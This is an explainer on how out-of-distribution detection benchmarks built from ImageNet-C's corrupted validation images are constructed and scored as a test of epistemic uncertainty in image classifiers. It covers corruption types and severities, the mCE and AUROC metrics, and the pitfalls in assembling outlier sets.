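# Testing Epistemic Uncertainty by Rejecting Corrupted ImageNet Images: How the Benchmarks Are Built and Scored

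## Why classifiers are tested on rejecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means distinguishing inputs that resemble a model's training data from inputs that don't. Researchers often use it to test uncertainty estimates. Many models give an uncertainty score with each prediction, which should be higher when the model has learned little from training about that kind of input. A common test for image classifiers uses ordinary photographs from the ImageNet dataset as the familiar images and blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted copies of them as the unfamiliar ones. The reasoning is that a good score should let a user reject the copies and keep the originals.

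### What an ImageNet classifier does

"ImageNet" here means the classification set of a competition that ran every year from 2010. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the set has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, the latter split into fifty per class. Each photograph has exactly one label. Some of the distinctions are very fine, since 120 of the classes are dog breeds.

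The classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of an image into one real number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the thousand logits z₁, …, z₁₀₀₀ into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

An ImageNet classifier gives every class a positive probability, the probabilities add up to one, and the class with the largest is the answer. There is no option for "none of these", so every input gets a class. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) gave an ImageNet network a photograph of rocks, and the network classified it as "baseball".

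Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce flat probabilities, around 0.001 for each class, which would signal that the answer shouldn't be trusted. Softmax is part of the reason, because it depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 2, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.79, and so do logits of 12, 10 and 10. Softmax therefore discards the overall strength of the network's response, which might have shown that the picture was unfamiliar.

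### Rejection by threshold

The usual remedy is to let the system decline to answer. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, call the standard recipe "reject-or-classify" and trace it to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. It needs a fixed threshold θ and an uncertainty score u(x), a single number for each image that is higher when the model is less certain. If u(x) is below θ, the system outputs the most probable class. Otherwise it abstains. Depending on the application, abstaining can mean giving no prediction, calling in a human or steering towards a safe state, as Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) note in *In or Out?*.

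The threshold θ is set using only familiar images. According to Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, a common choice is to run the model on a fresh set of them and put θ at the 95th percentile of their scores. With 10,000 such images, the system then rejects the 500 with the highest scores, although they are ordinary members of the set. The designer fixes this 5% rejection rate in advance, but familiar images alone can't show how many unfamiliar ones the threshold will catch. Lowering θ rejects more unfamiliar images, but also more familiar ones.

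A classifier can fail to reject nearly all images of an unfamiliar class. ImageNet has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals. Bitterwolf and colleagues took the combination of network and uncertainty score that did best overall in their study and set the threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet images. It also accepted 98% of their photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions. It accepted 84% of donut photographs, most often confusing donuts with bagels, which do have a class. The fur seals were recognizable in the photographs, since a network of the same type whose longer list of classes included fur seals identified them correctly 92% of the time.

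### Two sources of uncertainty

A classifier can give its top class a low probability for more than one reason, and the reason matters for rejection. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from ambiguity in the input itself, so more training data would not remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz illustrate the difference with a classifier whose only classes are cows and camels. If a photograph shows one of the two animals but is too blurry for anyone to say which, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and a million more photographs of cows and camels would not resolve it. If the photograph shows a screwdriver, the uncertainty is epistemic, because nothing in the training set looks like that. Collecting pictures of screwdrivers and giving them a class would resolve it.

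A classifier could give the same output, half cow and half camel, for a photograph of a screwdriver and one of a cow that is hard to identify. Someone who wants to filter out screwdrivers may not want to lose every difficult cow too. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) gives this as a reason for wanting separate estimates, because a filter for unfamiliar inputs should respond to epistemic uncertainty and not to ambiguity in familiar images. A filter that uses a single number for total uncertainty cannot separate the two.

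The corrupted-image test counts blur as unfamiliarity, which is a little awkward because the example of aleatoric uncertainty is a blurry photograph. Some blurred pictures may well cause both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

### Two ways for an image to be unfamiliar

A blurred photograph of a dog looks different from the training images, but "dog" (or the right breed) is still the correct answer. Researchers call this *covariate shift*, a change in how images look that leaves their classes unchanged. The fur seal is a case of *semantic shift*, the appearance of classes that the model was never trained on. For a classifier of dogs and cats, the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) gives a dog in a raincoat against a dark background as an example of covariate shift and a fox as an example of semantic shift.

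*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. P_tr and P_te are the distributions of the training and test data, x is an image and y is its label. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, P_tr(x) ≠ P_te(x), but the relation between image and label stays the same, P_tr(y|x) = P_te(y|x). Under semantic shift, the training and test data share no classes. The paper lists ImageNet-C, the standard collection of corrupted validation images, under covariate shift.

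Abstaining on the fur seal loses nothing, because all thousand possible answers are wrong, but abstaining on a blurred dog may well give up a correct answer. The same threshold rule applies to both: the system flags an input if its score exceeds the threshold. As Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the benchmark is the same binary problem whether the outliers are new classes, corrupted data or images from another domain. Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" differently, however. Bitterwolf and colleagues reserve it for images that contain none of the trained classes, which would exclude the blurred dog, while Yang and colleagues note that recent work on OOD detection also includes covariate shift.

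### Why epistemic uncertainty needs a stand-in

Aleatoric uncertainty should be high where people disagree about what an image shows, so researchers can check an estimate of it fairly directly by asking several people to label the image. Mucsányi and colleagues did this with ImageNet-ReaL, a set of new labels that multiple annotators gave to the ImageNet validation images. They compared the spread of each image's labels with the model's estimate.

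Epistemic uncertainty has no such reference available. Paplhám and colleagues make the difficulty precise with a quantity called *regret*, which is the model's expected loss on an image minus the expected loss of the best possible predictor, which uses the true label probabilities. Regret is the error due to the model not having learned those probabilities. Common epistemic scores, including the mutual information computed from ensembles of networks, estimate regret.

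Computing regret requires the true probabilities, which a single label does not supply. Suppose a model gives a murky photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a cow and 0.1 of showing a camel, and the dataset labels it "cow". Under log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, the model's loss is 0.105. If the true probability of "cow" is also 0.9, the regret is zero. If it is 0.7, the regret is 0.154. The label and the measured loss are the same in both cases, so nothing in the dataset distinguishes them.

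Paplhám and colleagues could calculate regret on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with about fifty human labels each, by treating the spread of the labels as the truth. Few datasets have that many labels per image. Unlike aleatoric uncertainty, regret also depends on the particular model and its training set as well as on the image. So although annotators can record once that an image is ambiguous, they cannot record in advance how much a future network will fail to learn about it.

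So researchers turned to tasks on which a good epistemic score should do well. One is active learning, where the score picks which images to label next, but this requires retraining the model after each round of labels. Another is selective prediction, where the model may skip the images it is most likely to get wrong. This task is better suited to estimates of total uncertainty, because the model is also likely to get ambiguous images wrong. OOD detection takes less computation than active learning and seems to test epistemic uncertainty more directly than selective prediction. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, count OOD detection among the standard tasks for evaluating uncertainty and say it is most often used as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty.

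It is reasonable to expect a model to be more uncertain about unfamiliar images. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to reflect lack of knowledge, and Hofman and colleagues call an input from a distribution the model has never met "the prototypical case of ignorance". An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data, shows why the score might rise on such inputs. Training pulls the members towards the same answers on images like those in the training set. It doesn't do this for other images, so the members can disagree on them, and the usual epistemic scores measure disagreement. Training on more images of the new sort would make the members agree on them, which fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data can reduce.

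The test is also practical because the experimenter assembles the two groups of images and so knows which images are familiar and which are unfamiliar without paying annotators. The uncertainty score can be in any unit, as long as it is higher on the unfamiliar group.

How directly rejecting unfamiliar images tests epistemic uncertainty depends on how the term is defined. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz relate epistemic uncertainty to how untypical an input is of the training data, and under that definition OOD detection measures it almost directly. If epistemic uncertainty means regret, the test also assumes that the model has the most left to learn on unfamiliar inputs. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) calls the assumption that these inputs should show higher epistemic uncertainty debatable even in conventional settings.

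Researchers still usually run these tests on image classifiers, partly because they know what the training data contains. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses image classifiers because developers of large language models often do not disclose their training sets, which are so vast that it is unclear what would count as out-of-distribution. With ImageNet, anyone can look up the 1,000 classes and the training photographs.

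### The test in outline

Mucsányi and colleagues ran a version of the test with all the usual parts. They used unmodified ImageNet validation images as the inliers and an equal number of corrupted copies from ImageNet-C as the outliers. The copies covered all of ImageNet-C's corruptions at severity two on a scale from 1 to 5, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by 27%. They used the model to compute one uncertainty score for each image. They then replaced the original class labels with 0 for clean or 1 for corrupted and measured how well the scores separated the two groups. Their metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inlier, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Anyone running such a test has to choose which corruptions to use and how strong to make them, how to combine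 the corrupted and clean images, how to get a single score from the network, and which metric to apply to the scores.

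## How ImageNet-C corrupts the validation images

ImageNet-C is a collection of damaged copies of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it to measure how well classifiers classify low-quality images, and other researchers later reused the copies as outliers. Fifteen algorithms each imitate a common kind of damage at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), which produces 75 versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million files.

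### The fifteen corruptions

The corruptions fall into four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every color value, much as a camera does in low light. Shot noise imitates the randomness of light arriving in discrete units, and impulse noise scatters extreme values over the image, as bit errors can. Brightness counts as a weather corruption because it varies with daylight. Elastic distortion stretches or contracts small regions of the image.

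The public ImageNet-C code fixes the settings for each severity, and YAMLE, a machine learning package, contains an adapted copy with all of them. On a color scale from 0 to 1, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 at severity 1 and 0.38 at severity 5. Impulse noise overwrites 3% of the color values at severity 1 and 27% at severity 5. The contrast corruption pulls every pixel towards the image's average color, leaving 40% of the original difference at severity 1 and 5% at severity 5.

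Different corruptions reduce accuracy by different amounts, even at the same severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich report the error rates of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, averaged over the five severities of each corruption. AlexNet misclassified 43.5% of clean images, 56.5% of brightened images and 92.3% of images with impulse noise. Its error rates for the four blurs ranged from 78.6% to 82.6%. To judge how badly a study's images were damaged, readers therefore need to know the corruption as well as the severity.

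### What each blur does to the pixels

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of several pixels. The four blurs in ImageNet-C differ mainly in which pixels go into the average and how much each one counts.

*Defocus blur* imitates an out-of-focus lens. It replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels in a disc around it, weighted nearly equally. The disc's radius is 3 pixels at severity 1, so each average covers about 29 pixels. At severity 5, the radius is 10 pixels and each average covers about 317. At that severity, a sharp edge between black and white becomes a ramp about 21 pixels wide, in an image that is usually 224 pixels across. Fine texture such as fur disappears well before the animal's outline does.

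*Frosted glass blur* first applies a weak Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with those around it and gives nearer pixels more weight. It then swaps each pixel with another a short random distance away, in some cases several times, and blurs the result again. The swaps keep the colors roughly where they were but scramble the edges, much as a textured window pane does.

*Motion blur* imitates a camera that moves while the shutter is open. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a straight line through it, so detail smears along the line and survives better across it. The algorithm picks the line's angle at random from a 90-degree range for each image. The weights fall off with distance from the center of the line. At severity 1, the line extends 10 pixels each way, but the pixels at its ends have less than 1% of the central pixel's weight. At severity 5, it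 extends 20 pixels each way and the end pixels still have about 41%, so the smear is longer and more even.

*Zoom blur* imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject. The algorithm enlarges the image in a series of small steps, crops each enlargement to the original size and averages the results with the original. Enlargement moves every point outwards except the center. At severity 5, the largest magnification is 1.3, which moves a point 80 pixels from the center by 24 pixels. An object in the middle of the frame therefore stays much sharper than its surroundings.

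The table gives the settings that YAMLE's copy of the code uses for full-sized images. They are in pixels, except for the number of rounds and the approximate magnification. YAMLE's developers rewrote the motion blur to avoid a particular image library and the pixel swaps to make them faster, so the copy's output may differ slightly from the original files.

| Blur | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
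|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | radius of the disc | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Frosted glass | width of the Gaussian blur | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Frosted glass | largest swap distance | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Frosted glass | rounds of swaps | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Motion | reach of the line each way | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Motion | width of the weights | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Zoom | largest magnification | 1.1 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
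| Gaussian (extra) | width of the Gaussian blur | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Gaussian blur, in the last row, belongs to a set of four extra corruptions, one for each group, that are separate from the main fifteen. The other three are speckle noise, which is stronger on brighter pixels; spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens; and saturate, which makes colors stronger or weaker. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied these so that researchers could tune their methods without using the fifteen test corruptions.

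Not all sources separate the main corruptions from the extra ones. TensorFlow, a machine learning library, lists "15 + 4" corruptions in its edition of the dataset, while *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, counts 19. TorchUncertainty, a software library for uncertainty methods, lists the extra corruptions as a fifth download next to the four main groups. A result for "ImageNet-C blur" therefore may or may not include Gaussian blur.

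### How realistic the damage is

All of these blurs are computed from the flat image, without depth information. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) criticizes ImageNet-C for applying the same motion blur to the whole image, regardless of how far each object was from the camera. When a real camera moves sideways, nearby objects smear more than distant ones. Defocus blur also varies with distance, since a real lens that misses the subject usually has something else in focus.

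This matters less if classifiers react similarly to artificial and real blur, and there is some evidence that they do. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from 100 of the ImageNet classes to compare with the artificial blurs. They found that results on synthetic corruptions correlate with results on natural ones. This correlation supports using ImageNet-C to compare classifiers, but it is weaker support for treating a score as the error rate to expect from a real out-of-focus camera.

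### Random variation, storage and smaller editions

Real fog varies, so Hendrycks and Dietterich randomized the corruptions where they could. Each foggy image has its own cloud pattern. For frost, the code picks one of several pictures of ice, crops it at a random place and lays it over the photograph. Noise, snow, frosted glass, motion blur and elastic distortion also involve chance. Defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression always give the same result for the same photograph and severity.

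Because the corruption code is partly random, two people who run it will get different images. The authors therefore published the finished files and strongly recommend using them instead of corrupting images in memory, according to their instructions as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Users of TensorFlow's edition generate the images themselves from the original photographs, but the randomness is fixed, so every run gives the same output. A later version of that edition corrected the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing, so even two careful studies may have used slightly different pixels.

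The published files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out, an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. The same must be true of the other corruptions. This damage is small compared with that in the images where JPEG compression is the intended corruption.

Several smaller versions exist for quicker experiments. Tiny ImageNet-C has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the corruptions to the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are 32 by 32 pixels. The smaller versions use the same algorithms with different settings. In YAMLE's copy, the strongest Gaussian noise for 32-pixel images has a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.38 for full-sized images, and the strongest defocus disc has a radius of 1.5 pixels.

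Results on small images don't reliably carry over to ImageNet-C, so a method has to be tested on ImageNet-C directly. In an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that performance on corrupted 32-by-32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

### Measuring accuracy on corrupted images

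In the original benchmark, the classifier has to name the object in spite of the damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

where x is a clean image with label y, drawn from the ordinary data distribution D, c is a corruption drawn from a set C, and f is the classifier. In words, it is the probability of a correct answer, averaged over corruptions. The corruption c changes the image x but not the label y, so the original class remains the only correct answer.

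The data files follow the same convention. *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes the smaller CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, which has one file for each corruption. Each file starts with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same images at severity 5. All the corruption files share a single label file. A classifier gets no credit for abstaining on a badly damaged image, although researchers who reuse the images disagree about whether it should.

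Corrupted images keep their original labels, but this is harder to justify at the highest severity. The ImageNet-C paper describes the damage as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object, which makes classification impractical. Even a person could not give the original label for some of those images.

The benchmark's main score compares a classifier's errors with AlexNet's. For a corruption c, let E_{s,c} be the share of images that the classifier gets wrong at severity s, and let A_{s,c} be the same figure for AlexNet. The *corruption error* is

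CE_c = (E_{1,c} + E_{2,c} + E_{3,c} + E_{4,c} + E_{5,c}) / (A_{1,c} + A_{2,c} + A_{3,c} + A_{4,c} + A_{5,c})

usually written as a percentage. Averaging it over the fifteen corruptions gives the *mean corruption error*, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others. Without it, noise, on which nearly everything fails, would weigh more heavily in the average than brightness.

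ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network than AlexNet, has a corruption error of 75% on defocus blur, meaning that its error rate is 75% of AlexNet's. AlexNet's average error rate on defocus blur is 82.0%, so ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61.5% of the defocused images, compared with 23.9% of the clean ones. On frosted glass blur, where AlexNet's error rate is almost the same, ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 89% and misclassifies about 74% of the images. The choice of blur alone can therefore change a network's error rate by around 12 percentage points.

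ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% is well below AlexNet's, but ResNet-50 also makes far fewer mistakes on clean images, and a more accurate network will tend to get more corrupted images right even if corruption raises its error just as much. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a *relative* corruption error, subtracting each network's clean error from its error at every severity. On defocus blur, AlexNet's error rises by 38.5 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 37.6. Over all fifteen corruptions, ResNet-50's relative score is 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. They concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks.

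Clean accuracy doesn't fully explain a network's mCE. DenseNet-121 has a clean error of 25.6%, which is higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE is lower, at 73.4%. Training also affects mCE. On the ImageNet-C leaderboard for ResNet-50, the best combination of training methods reduced mCE from 76.7% to 53.6% with almost no change in clean error.

### The rule against training on the corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how classifiers handle corruptions they were not trained on. People easily cope with unfamiliar changes to an image, they note, such as a new Instagram filter. A network trained on the fifteen corruptions could score well without this general ability. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite Vasiljevic and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it handle other types.

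The 2018 version of the ImageNet-C paper says that networks should not be trained on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages this and says researchers should state clearly whether they have done it. Training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, is allowed, as are routine steps like cropping and mirroring the training images.

The rule was easy to follow when classifiers trained on ImageNet alone. Many current networks first train on huge collections of web images, which nobody has screened for blur. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a widely used collection of this kind, and easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's blur, noise, weather and digital corruptions. They conclude that most of ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for networks trained on such data. A low error on ImageNet-C might mean that a network generalizes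 well, or only that it trained on many similar images.

### How current models do

Recent networks make far fewer errors than ResNet-50 did. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several large pretrained networks by keeping each one fixed and training only a simple linear classifier on top of it, using clean ImageNet images. The DINOv3 network itself has the lowest mCE:

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | mCE |
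|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0% |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0% |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0% |

DINOv3's mCE of 19.6% is its error relative to AlexNet's. AlexNet's error rate averages about 79% over the fifteen corruptions, so DINOv3 gets very roughly 15% of the corrupted images wrong, only a little above its 11.6% on clean images. DINOv3's inputs were 448 or 512 pixels a side instead of the usual 224, so its score isn't strictly comparable with ResNet-50's.

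Strong networks still score differently on ImageNet-C when all 1,000 classes are used. EVA-CLIP and DINOv2, for example, differ by less than one percentage point on clean images but by almost nine on mCE. Li and colleagues found that scores had reached a plateau across a large set of models, but they tested a version with 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", which is a much easier task than 1,000 narrow ones. Their own, stranger distortions still produced large differences between the models.

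*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the measure to models that answer questions about images. It computes an mCE over 49 types of corruption, using a different reference model in place of AlexNet. Qwen3-VL-30B has the best result on one of the two question sets, at 62.9% of the reference model's error rate. This result isn't comparable to DINOv3's 19.6%, because an mCE depends on the reference model, the images and the task.

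## How corrupted images are made into an outlier set

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to measure accuracy, so it has no designated outlier set. To make one, researchers start with 75 corrupted copies of each validation image and choose which copies to use, how many to compare with each clean image, and how to prepare both groups for the network. Because these choices can differ, two studies can both report an "AUROC on ImageNet-C" for quite different tests.

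### Which corruptions

The simplest outlier set has one corruption at one strength. In *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, Krishnan and Tickoo (2020) compared the 50,000 clean validation images with 50,000 copies that had Gaussian blur at severity 5. Their uncertainty score was the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is higher when the network spreads its probability over more classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.934. Its detection accuracy, the best accuracy any single threshold achieves when both groups count equally, was 0.861. Its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) was 0.937 with the blurred images as the group to detect and 0.928 with the clean ones.

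In an appendix, Krishnan and Tickoo repeated the test with sixteen corruptions, one at a time. The table gives the same network's AUROC for ten of them.

| Corruption | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.99 |
| Frosted glass blur | 0.95 |
| Defocus blur | 0.94 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.93 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.92 |
| Fog | 0.89 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.88 |
| Pixelation | 0.82 |
| Saturation | 0.74 |
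| Brightness | 0.71 |

Scores on the easiest and hardest corruptions differ by 0.28, while the eight methods in the paper's main comparison differ by only 0.04 on Gaussian blur. The choice of corruption can therefore matter far more than the choice of method.

Krishnan and Tickoo took over the set-up of *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). The sixteen corruptions in their results are twelve of ImageNet-C's main fifteen (all but motion blur, snow and JPEG compression) and all four extras, including Gaussian blur. A reader comparing this study with one that uses the standard fifteen has to look up the individual corruptions, because the averages cover different sets.

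A corruption that is easy for one detector can be hard for another. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests a method that checks whether an image's latent variables, the internal values that a model assigns to it, follow the expected distribution. The method's lowest AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 0.6, for the contrast corruption. Contrast was the easiest corruption for Krishnan and Tickoo's ResNet-50. The two studies used different images and severities, but researchers still can't assume that a corruption will be easy for every method.

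### Which severities

Stronger corruption is usually easier to detect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, used the clean ImageNet validation set as inliers and the eight corruptions in ImageNet-C's blur and digital groups, at all five severities, as outliers. They compared nine detection methods on three networks and averaged the results for each severity.

The paper's own method, also called EPA, uses the network's *features*, the numbers in the layer just before the logits. The features of training images lie mostly along a limited set of directions. EPA measures the angle θ(x) between a new image's features and the space that those directions span. If 90% of the feature vector's length lies within that space, the angle is about 26 degrees, and if only half does, it is 60 degrees. EPA then adds the entropy H(x) of the predicted probabilities:

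EPA(x) = β θ(x) + H(x)

The factor β brings the two parts to a similar scale. It equals the largest entropy in a sample of training images divided by the smallest angle. A higher EPA score means the image is more likely to be an outlier.

EPA had the highest average AUROC at every severity. Zhang and colleagues plot the averages but don't list the values, and they describe severity 1 as the hardest and severity 5 as the easiest. The averages combine the four blurs with the four digital corruptions, so they don't show how well any of the nine methods detects blur alone.

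*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) lists AUPRs by severity for CIFAR-10 against its corrupted copies, averaged over 19 corruptions. The ordinary network's uncertainty score is one minus its largest probability. DAPPr is the method the paper proposes.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DAPPr | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

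Guessing would score about 0.5 if both halves were the same size, so neither method does much better than chance at severity 1. Both scores rise by about 0.2 from severity 1 to severity 5, while the two methods' scores never differ by more than 0.05.

Detection does not always get easier as severity rises, though. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) tests GLOW, a model that estimates how probable an image is, on the same kind of CIFAR-10 copies. With one scoring method, the AUROC rose from 0.55 at severity 1 to 0.86 at severity 5 for Gaussian blur, but only from 0.59 to 0.69 for motion blur. For frosted glass blur it stayed between 0.15 and 0.20 at every severity, so the method usually rated clean images as more likely outliers than frosted ones.

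No severity level is obviously right. Detectors score well at severity 5, but the damage may hide the object completely. At severity 1, a detector can score badly just because the corrupted copies hardly differ from the originals. Mucsányi and colleagues use severity 2, near the mild end, for every corruption.

### Mild blur as a "soft" outlier

Some researchers blur the images themselves instead of using the ready-made files. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) does this with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and calls the results "soft-OOD", in contrast to "hard-OOD" images, which belong to none of the classes the classifier was trained on. The blurred images keep their original labels, and the classifier's probabilities for them are still meaningful.

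The blur replaces each pixel with a Gaussian-weighted average of the 3-by-3 square around it, using a standard deviation between 0.1 and 2.0. At 2.0, the central pixel contributes about 13% of the average, so the blur is close to a plain average of nine pixels. At 0.1, the neighboring pixels get practically no weight, and a copy made near that end of the range is identical to its original after rounding. If the outlier set contains such copies, no uncertainty score can separate it perfectly from the originals.

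The study trained ensembles of twenty networks and compared estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, averaging over several formulas for each. SVHN, the "hard" outlier set in this table of AUROCs, contains photographs of house numbers.

| Inliers | Outliers | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-10 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred CIFAR-100 | 0.714 | 0.776 |
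| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.945 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.849 | 0.740 |

The epistemic scores did better on blurred images, as the researchers had expected, but the aleatoric scores did better on house numbers (SVHN). *From Risk to Uncertainty* argues that this is because the epistemic formulas estimate how far a prediction is from the true class probabilities, and a house number has no true probabilities over CIFAR's classes. Testing only with mild blur would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from testing only with SVHN about which scores are better at finding unfamiliar images.

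### One corruption at a time or all together

A researcher who uses several corruptions and severities can compute a separate AUROC for each combination or put all the corrupted copies into one outlier set. *The Signal in the Noise* keeps the corruptions separate but pools the five severities of each. Mucsányi and colleagues pool all the corruptions at one severity.

Pooling gives a single number that is easy to compare, but it can hide failures. If half the outliers had reduced contrast and half were brightened, Krishnan and Tickoo's ResNet-50 would score about 0.85, although it assigns high uncertainty to nearly all the low-contrast images and does badly on the bright ones. The pooled score also depends on the share of each corruption. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) points out that a ranking by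 pooled AUROC applies to one particular mix, and that images from a deployed camera won't have the same mix as ImageNet-C.

ImageNet-C includes each type of corruption in equal shares for convenience, although frost is likely to affect real photographs less often than poor focus does. If a study reports results for each type as well as the pooled result, readers can work out the result for a mix of corruptions closer to the one they expect.

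### How many copies of each photograph

Krishnan and Tickoo used one blurred copy of each clean image. Pooling everything in ImageNet-C would give 75 outliers for each inlier, and Zhang and colleagues' eight corruptions give eight per inlier at each severity. The ratio of outliers to inliers doesn't affect the expected AUROC but does affect AUPR, so an AUPR from a test with equal numbers of each isn't comparable with one from a test with many more outliers.

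More copies of the same photographs also add less information than an equal number of new photographs would, because a dog that is hard to recognize in the original is likely to be hard to recognize in every copy.

An advantage of using the same photographs in both halves, however, is that the two groups have the same objects in the same poses, with the same number of images per class. If a detector gives the blurred half higher scores, the reason can't be that this half contains more difficult dog breeds. Outliers from another dataset can differ in content, which could also explain a difference in scores.

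When a method needs data for adjusting its settings, no photograph should appear in both that data and the test set, because the method could otherwise be adjusted on a clean photograph and then tested on a blurred copy of it. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) reserves 5,000 validation images for calibration. The remaining 45,000 form the clean half of the test set, and their corrupted versions form the outlier half. In their tests on ImageNet-C, Movahhedrad and colleagues similarly keep all copies of a photograph on the same side of a split.

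### Resizing, cropping and compression

The two halves can also differ in ways unrelated to the intended corruption. Software usually prepares an ImageNet photograph by shrinking it until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cropping out the central 224 by 224 square. The ImageNet-C files are already 224 by 224 and need neither step. If a researcher loads both halves with the same code, it resizes and crops the corrupted images a second time.

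RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, made this mistake until May 2022, according to its documentation as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. Its code enlarged the ImageNet-C images to 256 pixels and cropped them back to 224. Correcting the error changed the ranking. RobustBench measures accuracy, but the same mistake would also distort a detection test. The extra resizing and cropping removes about 23% of the picture and makes every object look 14% larger. Enlarging the image also softens it slightly, because new pixels are filled in from their neighbors. A detector sensitive to size or sharpness could then separate the clean and corrupted images even if the corruption itself had no effect.

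JPEG compression can also reveal which images are outliers. The original ImageNet photographs are JPEG files, but shrinking them evens out much of the compression damage. The published ImageNet-C files were compressed again at their final size, so any traces of that compression, such as the edges of JPEG's 8-by-8-pixel blocks, are not shrunk before they reach the network. Strong blur or noise probably matters much more than these traces, so the risk is greatest at low severities and for gentle corruptions such as brightness.

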